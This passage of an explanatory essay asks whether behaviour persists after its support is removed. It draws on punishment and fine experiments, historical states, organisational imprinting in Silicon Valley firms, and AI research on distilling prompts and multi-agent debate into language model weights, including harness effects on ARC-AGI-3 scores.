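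A passive recipient cannot repay kindness or punish selfishness, so expectations about what the other person will do cannot explain this gap. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that the games changed people's preferences through habit. Their evidence for habit comes from a test in which participants solved three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The earlier games had a clear effect on the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but no significant effect on the 31 who got them all right. Peysakhovich and Rand suggest that people who stop to think can override the habit.

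The experiment has no neutral control, so the long games may have made people generous or the short ones may have made them selfish. Another experiment did compare central punishment with no punishment. People who had experienced the punishment gave more in a later dictator game, but they were not significantly more willing to punish selfishness themselves.

Peysakhovich and Rand also gave participants no feedback between the one-shot games, so nobody found out that generosity went unrewarded. The habit may have lasted only because nothing discouraged it, and it might have disappeared after a few rounds of losses.

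### An authority that covers only one game

Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, measured cooperation before, during and after a sanction. Their 272 students first played a single public goods game with no sanction, then played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In one of the two games, an authority took all the income of any member who contributed less than a set minimum. The minimum was all 20 tokens in some groups, while other groups voted on it and the lowest vote took effect. Control groups had no authority in either game.

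During these rounds, groups with an authority also contributed about three tokens more than the control groups in the game the authority did not cover. Almost all of the gain came from people who would have contributed something anyway, and free riders did not start contributing.

The researchers then ended the authority, and everyone played one more game with the same partners and another with strangers. People who had played under an authority contributed significantly more to their old partners than people in the control groups did. With strangers, the difference was significant only for those who had voted on the minimum. In both games, people who had played under an authority expected others to contribute more. They were also more willing to match others' contributions, which Engl and colleagues measured by asking how much they would contribute at each of the 21 possible averages of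 what others gave.

Contributions in the control groups were lower after the 20 rounds than before them, as members had watched cooperation decay. Contributions in the groups with an authority did not change significantly. The authority seems to have prevented disappointment without making people more cooperative than they were on arrival. Fehr and Gächter's partners fit this reading, since they gave about as much after losing punishment as newcomers did.

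The unregulated game may also explain why trust survived here and not in the experiments by Mulder and colleagues. In every round, members could see that others contributed without being forced to, which is evidence they never get when the sanction covers everything.

Two further treatments with 192 people tested whether voting mattered. When groups chose by majority between a minimum of 0 and one of 20, most chose 20 from the start, but the gain in the other game was only 0.7 tokens and not statistically significant. When the researchers imposed a minimum that rose gradually, as it had in the first voting groups, the gain again grew over time. Raising the minimum gradually therefore seems to matter more than who sets it. Engl and colleagues could not explain why a high minimum worked less well when groups chose it than when the researchers imposed it.

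Their follow-up consisted of two decisions in the same session, so it could not test whether the extra cooperation would have survived a few encounters with free riders. Fehr and Gächter's follow-up lasted ten rounds with feedback.

### A fine for late parents

A sanction can also cause a lasting increase in the behavior it was meant to prevent. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents often arrived after closing time and a teacher had to stay. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers. Parents who came at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The fine ended after 12 weeks, and the researchers kept counting for four more.

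| Period | Late arrivals per week, centers with the fine | Late arrivals per week, centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall after the fine ended. The design is strong for a field study, with random assignment and a control group that the researchers followed throughout. But the study covers only ten centers, and four weeks of follow-up is too short to show whether lateness would have declined by the next school year.

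One common explanation is crowding out, in which a payment displaces a moral or social reason for acting. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now regard the extra time as something they bought. Gneezy and Rustichini propose instead that parents learned something from the fine. The contract did not specify a penalty for coming late, so some parents may have feared that the center would eventually expel their child. Parents could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and canceling it did not bring back their uncertainty.

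The two explanations predict the same number of late parents but call for different remedies. If parents had learned that lateness was safe, a credible threat of expulsion should bring them back on time. If they had stopped feeling guilty, the center would have to restore their sense that lateness imposes on someone. A French city that fined late parents and kept expulsion as a last resort got the opposite result from Haifa. This fits the first explanation, but the city had also justified the fine to parents by the burden lateness puts on staff, so the result does not rule out the second.

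The initial rise in lateness may not be general either. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to online participants and asked how they expected to behave. Fines reduced the lateness participants expected, and the researchers did not find the predicted shift in moral judgments. Stated expectations are weaker evidence than parents' actual arrival times, and the study tested introducing a fine, not removing one.

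### How long could each effect last?

Optimistic beliefs about others last only as long as experience confirms them. Suppose three members of a four-person group are conditional cooperators, who each contribute the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round, and the fourth gives nothing once punishment ends. If the three start at 18 tokens, they give 12 in the second round, 8 in the third and just over 2 in the sixth. If the fourth member were also a conditional cooperator, all four could keep giving 18 indefinitely. Whether beliefs alone can sustain cooperation therefore depends more on who is in the group than on how long the sanction lasted.

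Cooperation based on a preference for matching others would fade in the same way, because people would give less as others did. People who prefer to give regardless of what others do should keep giving even after learning that others contribute little. The dictator games offer the best evidence that experience can create such a preference, but they show it only within minutes of the experience.

Habitual cooperation should last as long as the new situation resembles the old one and cooperating requires little sacrifice. Changes that make people stop and think should weaken the habit. Fehr and Gächter told their participants that a new experiment was beginning, which may be why the participants cut their contributions at once.

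Crowding out could last longest, because nothing in the situation necessarily restores the lost motive. What the parents learned could last as long, since they would believe it until the center gave them reason to doubt it. Both explanations predict that a group will stay worse off than if the sanction had never existed.

### States that no longer exist

To study effects over generations, economists compare places that a vanished state once ruled with places just outside it. In 2016 Sascha Becker and colleagues compared people in eastern Europe who live in the same country today but on opposite sides of the old Habsburg border. Those on the formerly Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more and reported less bribery. Comparing people within one country largely holds national law constant, but it cannot show whether the trust has become internal or is a response to local courts that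 still work better. If the courts do still work better, part of the original support is still in place.

Melissa Dell and colleagues made a similar comparison in Vietnam in 2018. The northern state of Dai Viet had governed through villages, which collected taxes and organized local affairs, while areas to the south belonged to the more loosely governed Khmer Empire. Villages on the Dai Viet side of the old boundary are better off today, and their residents cooperate more in providing local public goods. The villages may have kept up this organization after the state disappeared. The comparison assumes that villages on the two sides were otherwise alike before the boundary existed, which nobody can check directly because the period has so few records.

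Evidence from the Kuba Kingdom in Central Africa points the other way. The kingdom had courts, police and taxes, unlike the villages around it. In 2017 Sara Lowes and colleagues found that descendants of its people were less inclined to follow rules and more likely to cheat for money in experimental tasks than people whose ancestors had lived just outside. One interpretation is that parents who can rely on the state to enforce good behavior put less effort into teaching it, which would be crowding out across generations. But colonial rule may have affected the two populations differently, and people who moved into or out of the kingdom may have differed from those who stayed.

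Vietnam and Kuba may diverge because Dai Viet made villagers run their own affairs, whereas the Kuba courts and police did more of the enforcing for them, but two cases cannot establish this. Researchers could learn more from people who have moved away from such regions, because migrants take their habits and beliefs with them but leave the local courts and village councils behind.

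## Do firms keep traits from the environment in which they were founded?

Many firms keep features of the time and place of their founding, sometimes long after conditions have changed. It is harder to show that such a feature has become internal to the firm. In a study of California technology companies, about half had departed from their founder's ideas about how to employ people, though the typical company was only about six years old. The ideas survived much less often at companies where an outsider had become chief executive.

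### A stamp that outlasts its source

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe put forward the basic idea in 1965, in work reissued as *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010). He argues that the history of a type of organization determines some aspects of its present structure. He compared American industries by the period in which they took shape. Broadly, those that predated the factory still relied more on family labor, while later ones had more office staff.

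Researchers now call this organizational imprinting. In 2013 Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined it as a process in which an organization develops features that reflect its surroundings during a brief sensitive period, and keeps them even after the surroundings change considerably.

All three parts of the definition matter. Imagine a bank that opens while the law allows each bank only one office, and that still has one office 30 years later. If the law is still in force, the bank is obeying it. If the law ended last year, the bank may not have had a reason to expand yet, which is inertia. If the law ended 20 years ago and rivals with many branches have been taking its customers ever since, something about the bank itself is probably keeping it small. But the founder might have disliked branches anyway, so a researcher also needs to study banks that opened where the law was different.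 To show that the early years were a sensitive period, she would need banks that came under the law only years after opening and expanded once it ended.

Organizational sociologists often use "inertia" to mean active resistance to change, which is nearly the opposite of a trait lasting only because nothing has challenged it. A finding of "inertia" in their work may therefore be evidence that a trait is secure.

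### Firms whose founding world has gone

Victoria Johnson's 2007 history of the Paris Opera traces how an imprint forms. The Opera's founder, the poet Pierre Perrin, combined the form of a royal academy, which Louis XIV's court favored, with that of a commercial theater. The imprint therefore depended on Perrin's choices and the court's influence, as well as on the models available at the time. The Opera outlived the monarchy, but later governments also supported it, so this single case cannot show that it no longer needed a patron.

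In a 2003 study, Marquis examined company boards in American cities. Before air travel, companies mostly had to find directors nearby, so the boards in a city shared many members. Decades later, cities whose business communities formed in that period still had more locally shared directors than younger cities, which serve as a control. Companies founded in the older cities after air travel became common also followed the local custom. Since these companies had never faced the old travel constraint, the custom must have passed from one company to another or still have been useful for some other reason, such as how easily neighbors can meet.

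Aldas Kriauciunas and Prashant Kale studied Lithuanian firms in 2006. Central planning had ended, so the environment in which the firms were founded was gone. Firms with a stronger socialist imprint had more difficulty changing the knowledge they used in their operations, although the way managers searched for new knowledge also made a difference. Some old habits may have lasted only because retraining people and replacing equipment takes time. If so, they would eventually fade, and a single survey is not enough to distinguish slow fading from a lasting imprint.

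### Founders' models in Silicon Valley

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies collected much more detailed data. Its researchers sampled technology firms in Silicon Valley that had at least 10 employees and were no more than about 10 years old. They asked a founder whether he or she had had an organizational model or blueprint in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive (CEO) a parallel question about the present. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, sorted the answers by what was meant to attach employees to the firm, how the firm selected them and how it controlled their work. Of 36 possible combinations, five were common enough to name:

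| Model | Why employees stay | Basis for hiring | Means of control | Firms that still had the founder's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture | 25 of 49 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 6 of 13 |
| Commitment | Sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 7 of 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 5 of 8 |
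| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct oversight | 3 of 5 |

Of the 86 firms that began with one of these models, 46 still had it. If the CEOs' answers had been unrelated to the founders', we would expect about 14 matches. The other 70 firms began with less common combinations. Across all 156 firms, 75 had changed the founder's model in some way.

In many firms, though, a founder was still the CEO, so the agreement is unsurprising. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report in *Labor Pains* that 64% of the firms still run by a founder had changed none of the three elements, compared with 24% of those run by someone else. If we treat the founder as the scaffold, this comparison is the project's nearest equivalent to a removal test. It is a loose test, because investors may replace a founder to get a different kind of company. Still, the gap suggests that much of the persistence depended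 on the founder's presence.

Other evidence suggests that part of the founder's model had become built into the firm. The founder's model predicted how heavily a firm was staffed with managers and administrators at the time of the interviews, but the current CEO's model did not. This also makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their recollections to fit the company as it had become. If they had, the CEOs' answers should have matched present staffing at least as well.

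The project provides weaker evidence on whether the model came from the environment. All the firms started in the same region within roughly a decade, so most of the differences among them came from their founders. One clue is that the star model resembles the way universities employ scientists. About 42% of firms in medical technology or research began with it or a close variant, compared with under 2% of the others. But universities still existed, so the firms could have kept the model because scientists still expected it.

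### The cost of changing the model

Hannan and colleagues followed the firms until June 2001 to see how those that had changed their model fared. They counted a firm as failed if it closed, disappeared without a trace or was sold in what press reports indicated was a failure. The table compares firms with similar ones that had neither changed their model nor brought in an outside CEO. The hazard is the rate at which surviving firms fail.

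| Change before the follow-up | Firms | Hazard of failure | Monthly growth in market value after going public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside CEO only | 18 | 0.9 times | 1% lower, not statistically significant |
| New employment model only | 33 | 3.3 times | 5% lower |
| Both | 42 | 3.1 times | 3% lower |

The estimates are imprecise because only 28 of the 154 firms in this analysis failed. For firms that changed only their model, the margin of error runs from a risk of failure barely higher than normal to one nine times as high. Changing the model had no clear effect on a firm's chance of going public. The growth figures come from 42 firms. Hannan and colleagues calculate that a 5% monthly gap in growth would make the stable firm worth 5.8 times as much after three years. But their estimates imply that such gaps shrink slightly each month, which would reduce the figure to about 3.6.

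A summary from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) concludes that the deciding factor was whether the original employment model survived the transition to a new leader. The failure data fit this conclusion. The summary also attributes a temporary slowdown in stock growth to the arrival of a new leader, but the estimates show a clear slowdown only where the employment model had also changed.

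Firms in trouble may be more likely to change their model, which would make change look more dangerous than it is. Hannan and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only failures that happened after the interviews. They found no predictors of a change except industry, revenue and age, which their analysis took into account. They cannot rule out a hidden cause, such as a weak product that led managers to reorganize and later sank the firm.

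A penalty for change might hold a trait in place after its original support ends, as a ratchet holds cells in a group by harming those that leave. But about half of these firms changed their model anyway, so the penalty was a poor barrier. No one withdrew an outside support in the study, which measures the penalty for departing from a founding trait. A firm can incur that penalty whether or not its founding environment still exists.

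### How newcomers inherit the founder's choices

About 13% of employees in the Stanford firms left each year. At that rate, 43% of the original staff remain after six years and a quarter after ten. A founding trait that lasts for decades must therefore pass to people who never experienced the founding.

Routines are one way firms keep traits from their founding. New employees learn the routines by doing them, and the routines reinforce each other. A firm that trains its staff heavily gains more from policies that keep people, and a firm that keeps people gains more from training them. Changing one practice makes the other less useful, which is a small case of generative entrenchment. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) examined how founders' models shaped the development of personnel management in 100 young firms. Later managers thus inherited systems designed around ideas they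 might not have chosen.

Hiring can copy the trait more directly, because a firm that hires for cultural fit chooses people who resemble its current members, and those who fit badly may leave. This could help explain why none of the 11 firms founded on the commitment model had become a bureaucracy, while 12 of the 49 engineering firms had. With so few commitment firms, the difference could also be chance.

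Existing members may defend arrangements that give them status, income or security. Baron and colleagues cite health care organizations that began to evaluate and reward doctors by the number of patients they saw. The change caused bitter disputes and efforts to form unions because it conflicted with what doctors thought their job was. In the Stanford firms, a change of model increased staff turnover, apparently mostly among the longest-serving employees. If the turnover had come mainly from newcomers who expected the old model, it would have been highest among recent hires. But the researchers could not date the changes exactly, so in some firms high turnover may have preceded the change.

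If a new model does drive out the people who joined under the old one, the firm loses those most likely to restore the old model. A founding model could then be hard to change and equally hard to recover once changed. That would be a form of hysteresis, but nobody tracked the Stanford firms' models long enough to see whether any firm returned to its founding model.

Outsiders can also help preserve a trait if they see it as part of what makes an organization legitimate. Hannan and colleagues point out that a university can replace its textbooks often but would struggle to turn a liberal arts curriculum into vocational training, because students, staff and others regard the curriculum as part of what the university is. Similarly, American beer drinkers came to count only independent producers as microbreweries, so a small brewery that joined an industrial one could lose its standing even if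 its beer stayed the same. A trait that customers or regulators help maintain may not survive if their expectations change.

Stinchcombe proposed two further reasons why an organization's founding form might persist. It may still be the most efficient form, or the organization may face too little competition to need a better one. In the second case, the form persists through inertia alone, so a monopoly could keep its founding structure for a century and lose it within a few years of gaining a competitor.

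### Leaving an incubator

Business incubators give researchers a known date on which support ends, which studies of imprinting usually lack. They provide young firms with cheap space, shared services, advice and contacts for a few years, after which the firms have to leave. Michael Schwartz studied firms from German incubators. In 2009 he found that their risk of failure rose immediately after they left and, in some cases, stayed higher for several years. In 2013 he compared incubated firms with similar firms that had never had this support. The incubated firms were no more likely to survive over the long term, and those from some incubators were less likely to.

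Failures can rise after firms leave an incubator even if incubation did not weaken them. Suppose 30 in every 100 new firms have products that cannot cover their full costs. Outside an incubator, those 30 close within three years. Inside one, cheap rent keeps them open until they leave after three years, and they close in the following three. After six years, 70 firms remain in each group. Comparing survival before and after the support ends would make incubation look harmful, while stopping at the end of the support would make it look highly effective. Comparing the incubated firms with matched firms over all six years shows that, in this example, incubation only delayed the failures.

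Survival is also a crude measure of what a firm kept from its incubator. A company might fail even though its founders still used everything the incubator taught them, or survive because another landlord offered equally generous terms. To test imprinting, a researcher would have to record traits before firms leave the incubator, such as how they keep their accounts or whom they ask for advice, then check those traits years later and compare them with those of firms that never had the support.

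### Survivors, age and decay

Old firms that still look old-fashioned attract attention, while firms that died with their founding traits, or because they gave them up, are overlooked. Suppose half of 100 firms change their founding model, and 10% of the firms that keep it fail, compared with 30% of those that change it. The survivors would be 45 firms that kept the model and 35 that changed it. A researcher who studied only these survivors would find that 56% kept the model, though only 50% of the original firms did. Hannan and colleagues dealt with this bias when estimating the harm from changing models, but their counts of firms that kept the founder's model still include only firms that had survived long enough to enter the sample.

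The effects of a firm's age are also hard to separate from those of its environment. Among the Stanford firms, 8 founders had a bureaucratic model in mind, and 26 CEOs had one by the time of the interviews. Either the firms' aging or changes in Silicon Valley over the same period could explain the increase. Following the firms for longer would not fully separate the two, because a firm's age is always the current year minus its founding year. Similarly, the Lithuanian firms founded under socialism are older than those founded after it. The best remedy is to compare firms founded in the same years under different conditions, as economists do with places on either side of a former state's border.

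Imprints can also fade. Zeki Simsek and colleagues concluded in a 2015 review that they may persist, grow stronger, decay or change into something else. The Stanford counts allow a rough estimate of how fast firms lose them. If half of the firms change their founder's model within about six years, and the rate stays constant, about one in ten would still have it after 20 years. The rate probably isn't constant, though, since it might fall as routines settle and the least suitable models disappear, or jump when a founder retires.

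Marquis and Tilcsik allow for more than one sensitive period, so a merger or a crisis can give an old firm a new imprint. This is realistic, but it could make the theory impossible to refute if researchers identify a sensitive period only after they see a trait change. To test the theory, they would need to name the sensitive periods in advance, based on events such as a change of ownership, and then check whether traits acquired in those periods last longer than traits the same firms acquired at other times.

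## Can behavior induced by a prompt be moved into a model's weights?

Researchers can train a language model to do much of what it previously needed a prompt to do. In a 2022 experiment, a model trained this way kept about three quarters of the improvement from its instructions after they were removed. A single model can also learn part of what cooperating AI agents do better than one agent. Because a prompt is easy to delete, these experiments nearly always test the model without it, but few then test whether the behavior holds up under pressure.

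### Inside and outside the model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those predictions. Developers set the weights during training and normally don't change them while people use the model. The prompt, or context, is the text the model reads before it responds, often including instructions the user never sees. A harness is the code, tools and memory around the model. It assembles each prompt, runs any tools the model calls and stores information between responses.

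A prompt can act as a scaffold. A model responds politely while its prompt includes an instruction to be polite, but it returns to its earlier manner as soon as a developer deletes the instruction, because the prompt does not change its weights. People also revert when they no longer face punishment, but more slowly.

To make the behavior last, the developer has to change the weights. Training the model on the text of the prompt makes it more likely to produce text like the prompt, whereas the developer wants it to respond as if the prompt were present. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its prompt, a model predicts 64 next. If the model has instead been trained on the list, it does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it picks up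 the pattern if the text continues the counting.

### Context distillation

Askell and colleagues solved this problem with context distillation, which trains a model without a prompt to behave as it does with the prompt. The original model, with the prompt, acts as the teacher. A copy without the prompt is the student. Training minimizes

L(θ) = D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt and X is other text, drawn from a large collection. The teacher's probability for that text after reading the prompt is p₀(X | C), and the student's probability without the prompt is p_θ(X), which depends on its weights θ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two distributions P and Q over the possible next tokens, it is

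D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose a model can answer a complaint only with "Sorry" or "No". The teacher, which has a prompt that asks for politeness, gives "Sorry" a probability of 90%. The student, which has no prompt, starts at 50%. The divergence at the start of training is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. As training raises the student's probability of "Sorry", the divergence falls to 0.12 at 70% and to zero at 90%, where the student answers without the prompt as the teacher does with it.

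Some later methods reverse the order of the two distributions, which changes the mistakes that training penalizes most:

| Student's probability of "Sorry" | Original order, teacher first | Reversed order, student first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 0.07 |

In the original order, a student at 99% is further from the teacher than one at 70%, because it almost never gives the teacher's less common answer. In the reversed order, the student at 70% is further away, because this order penalizes a student more for often giving answers the teacher avoids than for dropping some of the teacher's rarer answers.

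### The first results

Askell and colleagues distilled into model weights a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Their larger distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted versions. In blind comparisons, people preferred the prompted version's responses about 53% of the time, which the researchers take as weak evidence that distillation lost something.

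*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a way to reuse a large teacher model's outputs. The teacher processes the text once with the prompt, and the researchers store its probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each position. Models of any size can then learn from the stored probabilities.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) applied the method to task instructions. The scores measure overlap with a reference answer, averaged over ten language tasks. The teacher scored 43.4 with its instructions. The student, which saw only the input, scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 afterward. In another experiment, the teacher worked through eight-digit additions step by step, and the student learned to give the answer directly. That ability also helped it with other questions.

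According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), Choi and colleagues distilled short prompts in 2022 that gave a model a persona for a conversation. The 2024 paper uses distillation to teach models new facts from documents.

### Learning from the student's own text

In these early methods, the student trained on text from a collection or from the teacher. In use, however, the student continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead to a situation that never came up in training. On-policy context distillation addresses this by having the student write a response without the prompt. The teacher then processes the same response with the prompt, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every token.

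Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, combined this change with the reversed divergence. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) adopted the same objective. The two changes can be made separately, as in *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), which changes only whose text the student trains on and keeps the teacher's distribution first in the divergence.

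Ye and colleagues tested two kinds of context. For mathematics and simple games, it consisted of lessons that a model had written after working on earlier problems. For medical questions and the detection of unsafe posts, it was a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that other researchers had optimized for the task. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers or games won:

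| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Older distillation, no prompt | On-policy distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing game, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Unsafe posts, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

In all four rows, the distilled models did better without the prompt than the original model did with it. Moving the prompt's effect into the weights would not by itself produce that extra gain. Ye and colleagues point out that the distilled models trained on problems the prompted model never saw, so part of the gain could come from practice. For mathematics and games, they saved the model every two training steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which favors the distilled models. The Sokoban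 test had only 128 games, and the two kinds of distillation differed by three games.

The teacher had to stay fixed. When it shared the student's changing weights, the Sokoban score was 18.8% instead of 53.9%, and training sometimes became unstable.

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) raises a more serious doubt about what the student learns. It gave the teacher a context that lacked the correct solution to the problem at hand, such as a solution to a different problem. Students still improved substantially on competition mathematics, in some settings more than students whose teacher had the correct solution. Better performance after distillation therefore does not prove that the prompt's content has moved into the weights. An experimenter needs a control student trained in the same way with an irrelevant prompt, just as the patch simulations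 needed populations that never had a scaffold.

### Distilling a group of agents into one model

Several copies of a model can outperform a single copy by criticizing one another's answers, but running them is slow and expensive. Distillation can train one model to reproduce the group's results. The group no longer exists afterward, so this is more like the fusion of the yeast plasmids than a group learning to stay together on its own.

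In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five agents with the same underlying model debate each question for up to three rounds. Each agent read the others' reasoning and revised its own. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer and used it to train single models, called students, in three ways. In the first, the student imitated the reasoning and the answer. In the second, it imitated several different routes to the same answer. In the third, process-aware distillation, another model learned from the debates to score individual steps, and the student then trained to earn high scores.

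On average, the distilled models improved on a single agent by 4.8% and did only slightly worse than the debating group, which suggests they kept most of the group's advantage. But the results varied widely. On grade-school mathematics, the original Qwen3-8B solved 88.2% of the problems. After it imitated the reasoning from a larger Qwen3 model's debates, its score fell to between 85.6% and 87.0%, depending on the training questions. Process-aware distillation instead raised its score, but by less than one point. The same method and teacher raised the score of a weaker model, Gemma-7B, from 51.1% to about 63%.

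Much of a gain like Gemma's might come from the teacher's size. The teacher in these runs had 32 billion parameters and the student had 7 billion, so the student might have learned almost as much from the large model working alone. Luo and colleagues compared their method with training on correct answers and with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output, but neither comparison isolates the contribution of the debate. They also report that distillation worked with self-consistency, in which a model answers a question several times without discussion and takes the most common answer, so some of the benefit may need no interaction among agents.

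The student's capacity sets another limit. Increasing the number of debating agents from 5 to 10 or 20 modestly improved an 8-billion-parameter student but not a 0.6-billion-parameter one, which sometimes got worse. The experiments covered only reasoning, not the tools and memory that many working groups of agents depend on. OPPO Research Institute's *Chain-of-Agents* (2025) distills several specialized agents into one model, then continues training it by trial and error. Both stages affect the final model, so its performance alone would not show how much it gained from the group.

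A navigation experiment makes it easier to see what the student kept. *What Can a VLA Learn from the Agent That Calls It?* (2026) starts with a model that turns images and instructions into movements. A separate language model agent could call this navigation model repeatedly and guide it. The researchers distilled 63 such sessions into the navigation model and tested it alone on 100 routes in 26 unfamiliar scenes:

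| System | Reached the goal area at some point | Finished there successfully | Typical time per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation model alone | 59 | 38 | 196 seconds |
| With the agent guiding it | 70 | 53 | 423 seconds |
| Distilled model alone | 64 | 57 | 114 seconds |

The distilled model kept less than half of the agent's advantage in reaching the goal area, but it was better at stopping once it got there. Its lead of four routes over the agent could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 19 routes over the original model is more convincing, and it achieved that lead without the agent.

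A group's procedures are not always worth keeping. In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) converted the workflows of agent groups into written instructions and tools for one agent, which moves the organization from the harness into the prompt without changing the weights. They then added the group's rules about which steps to take and in what order, and tested the agent on problems of estimating cause and effect. On the same problems, its normalized score rose by 19.6 points when they graded its choice of method and fell by 10.3 points when they graded the numerical error of its answer. Rules that steer an agent toward the expected method can also stop it from finding another that works. The share of a group's performance that survives distillation therefore depends on what the researchers measure.

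### Pressure on a distilled behavior

Weights do not mutate as genes do, so a distilled model's behavior stays the same unless someone trains it further. Under the same conditions, a test a year later would give the same result as a test today because nothing has changed. To learn more about whether the behavior lasts, an experimenter has to change the inputs, the prompt or the weights.

Distilled abilities carry over to unfamiliar inputs but weaken. In the debate experiments, average gains were 4% to 6% on the kind of question the model had trained on and 1% to 3% on other kinds. Distillation from mathematics debates also improved the larger students' meeting summaries, although the absolute scores stayed low.

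A prompt that asks for the opposite behavior is a harder test, because the training objective does not determine the outcome. For example, the student that now answers "Sorry" 90% of the time could be given a prompt asking for bluntness that would have cut the original model's probability of "Sorry" from 50% to 10%. If the student follows this prompt as fully as the original model did, it also drops to 10%. If the prompt only offsets the earlier training, the student ends up at 50%, and if the behavior has become rigid, it stays at 90%. All three students would have a training loss of zero. Neither yielding to the prompt nor withstanding it is always better, since a developer might want politeness to yield and a refusal to help with a crime to withstand it.

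Snell and colleagues come closest to such a test. They trained a student to connect four classification tasks with index numbers, so that the number alone would tell it which task to perform. They then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. In one version, each number appeared in training only with its own task's usual kind of text. The student scored 68% on a task when given the right number, and still scored 61% on it when given the number for a different task. It had learned to go by the type of text and largely ignored the prompt. When the researchers mixed the kinds of text, the student scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one. Whether a distilled behavior responds to a later prompt therefore depends partly on how varied the training text was.

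The mixed version also shows that a second round of distillation can overwrite the first. That second round trained the model directly against the earlier behavior, whereas a developer is more likely to lose the behavior by accident while training the model on something unrelated.

Most of the figures on forgetting measure a different loss, namely how much distillation damages a model's other abilities. Ye and colleagues checked this with a test of following instructions, unrelated to the distilled tasks:

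| Distilled task | Instruction following before | After older distillation | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.3 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Frozen Lake, a grid game | 67.3 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Sokoban | 82.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

The losses are small, as one might expect after only 50 training steps. After a safety prompt was distilled into the on-policy student, it kept its original score on medical questions, about four points above the older method.

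Other training can do far more damage. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on a large set of mathematics questions paired with only the correct answers, and its score on grade-school problems fell from 41.9% to 21.4%. When the same model learned from several lines of reasoning per question, taken from the debates, its score rose to 53.4%. Since further training on the same subject can nearly halve an ability, a distilled behavior may not survive unrelated training.

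A direct test would be to distill a behavior, train the model on something else, and then check for the behavior without the prompt. The control would be a model given the same later training but no distillation. If the behavior disappeared, the experimenter could distill the prompt again and see whether the model learned the behavior faster than the first time, just as reverted yeast evolved clusters faster when researchers selected for them again.

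### What the harness still supplies

Much of what a current AI system can do still depends on its harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score reflects how few actions a system needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives results for the same model in two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the provider's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

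| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figures are Astra's best scores in each harness, 62.7% in the standard one and 99.9% in the other, and they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the gap is about 36 points. The weights are the same, so the difference comes from what the harness preserves between requests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the new model improved greatly even without the extra support.

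Both harnesses present the game, pass on the model's actions and keep some record, so the comparison does not show what the weights could do alone. The better harness stores reasoning that the model itself produced, much as the wall in the earlier example lasts only because cells build it, so the comparison also does not show that the harness itself contains the knowledge of how to play.

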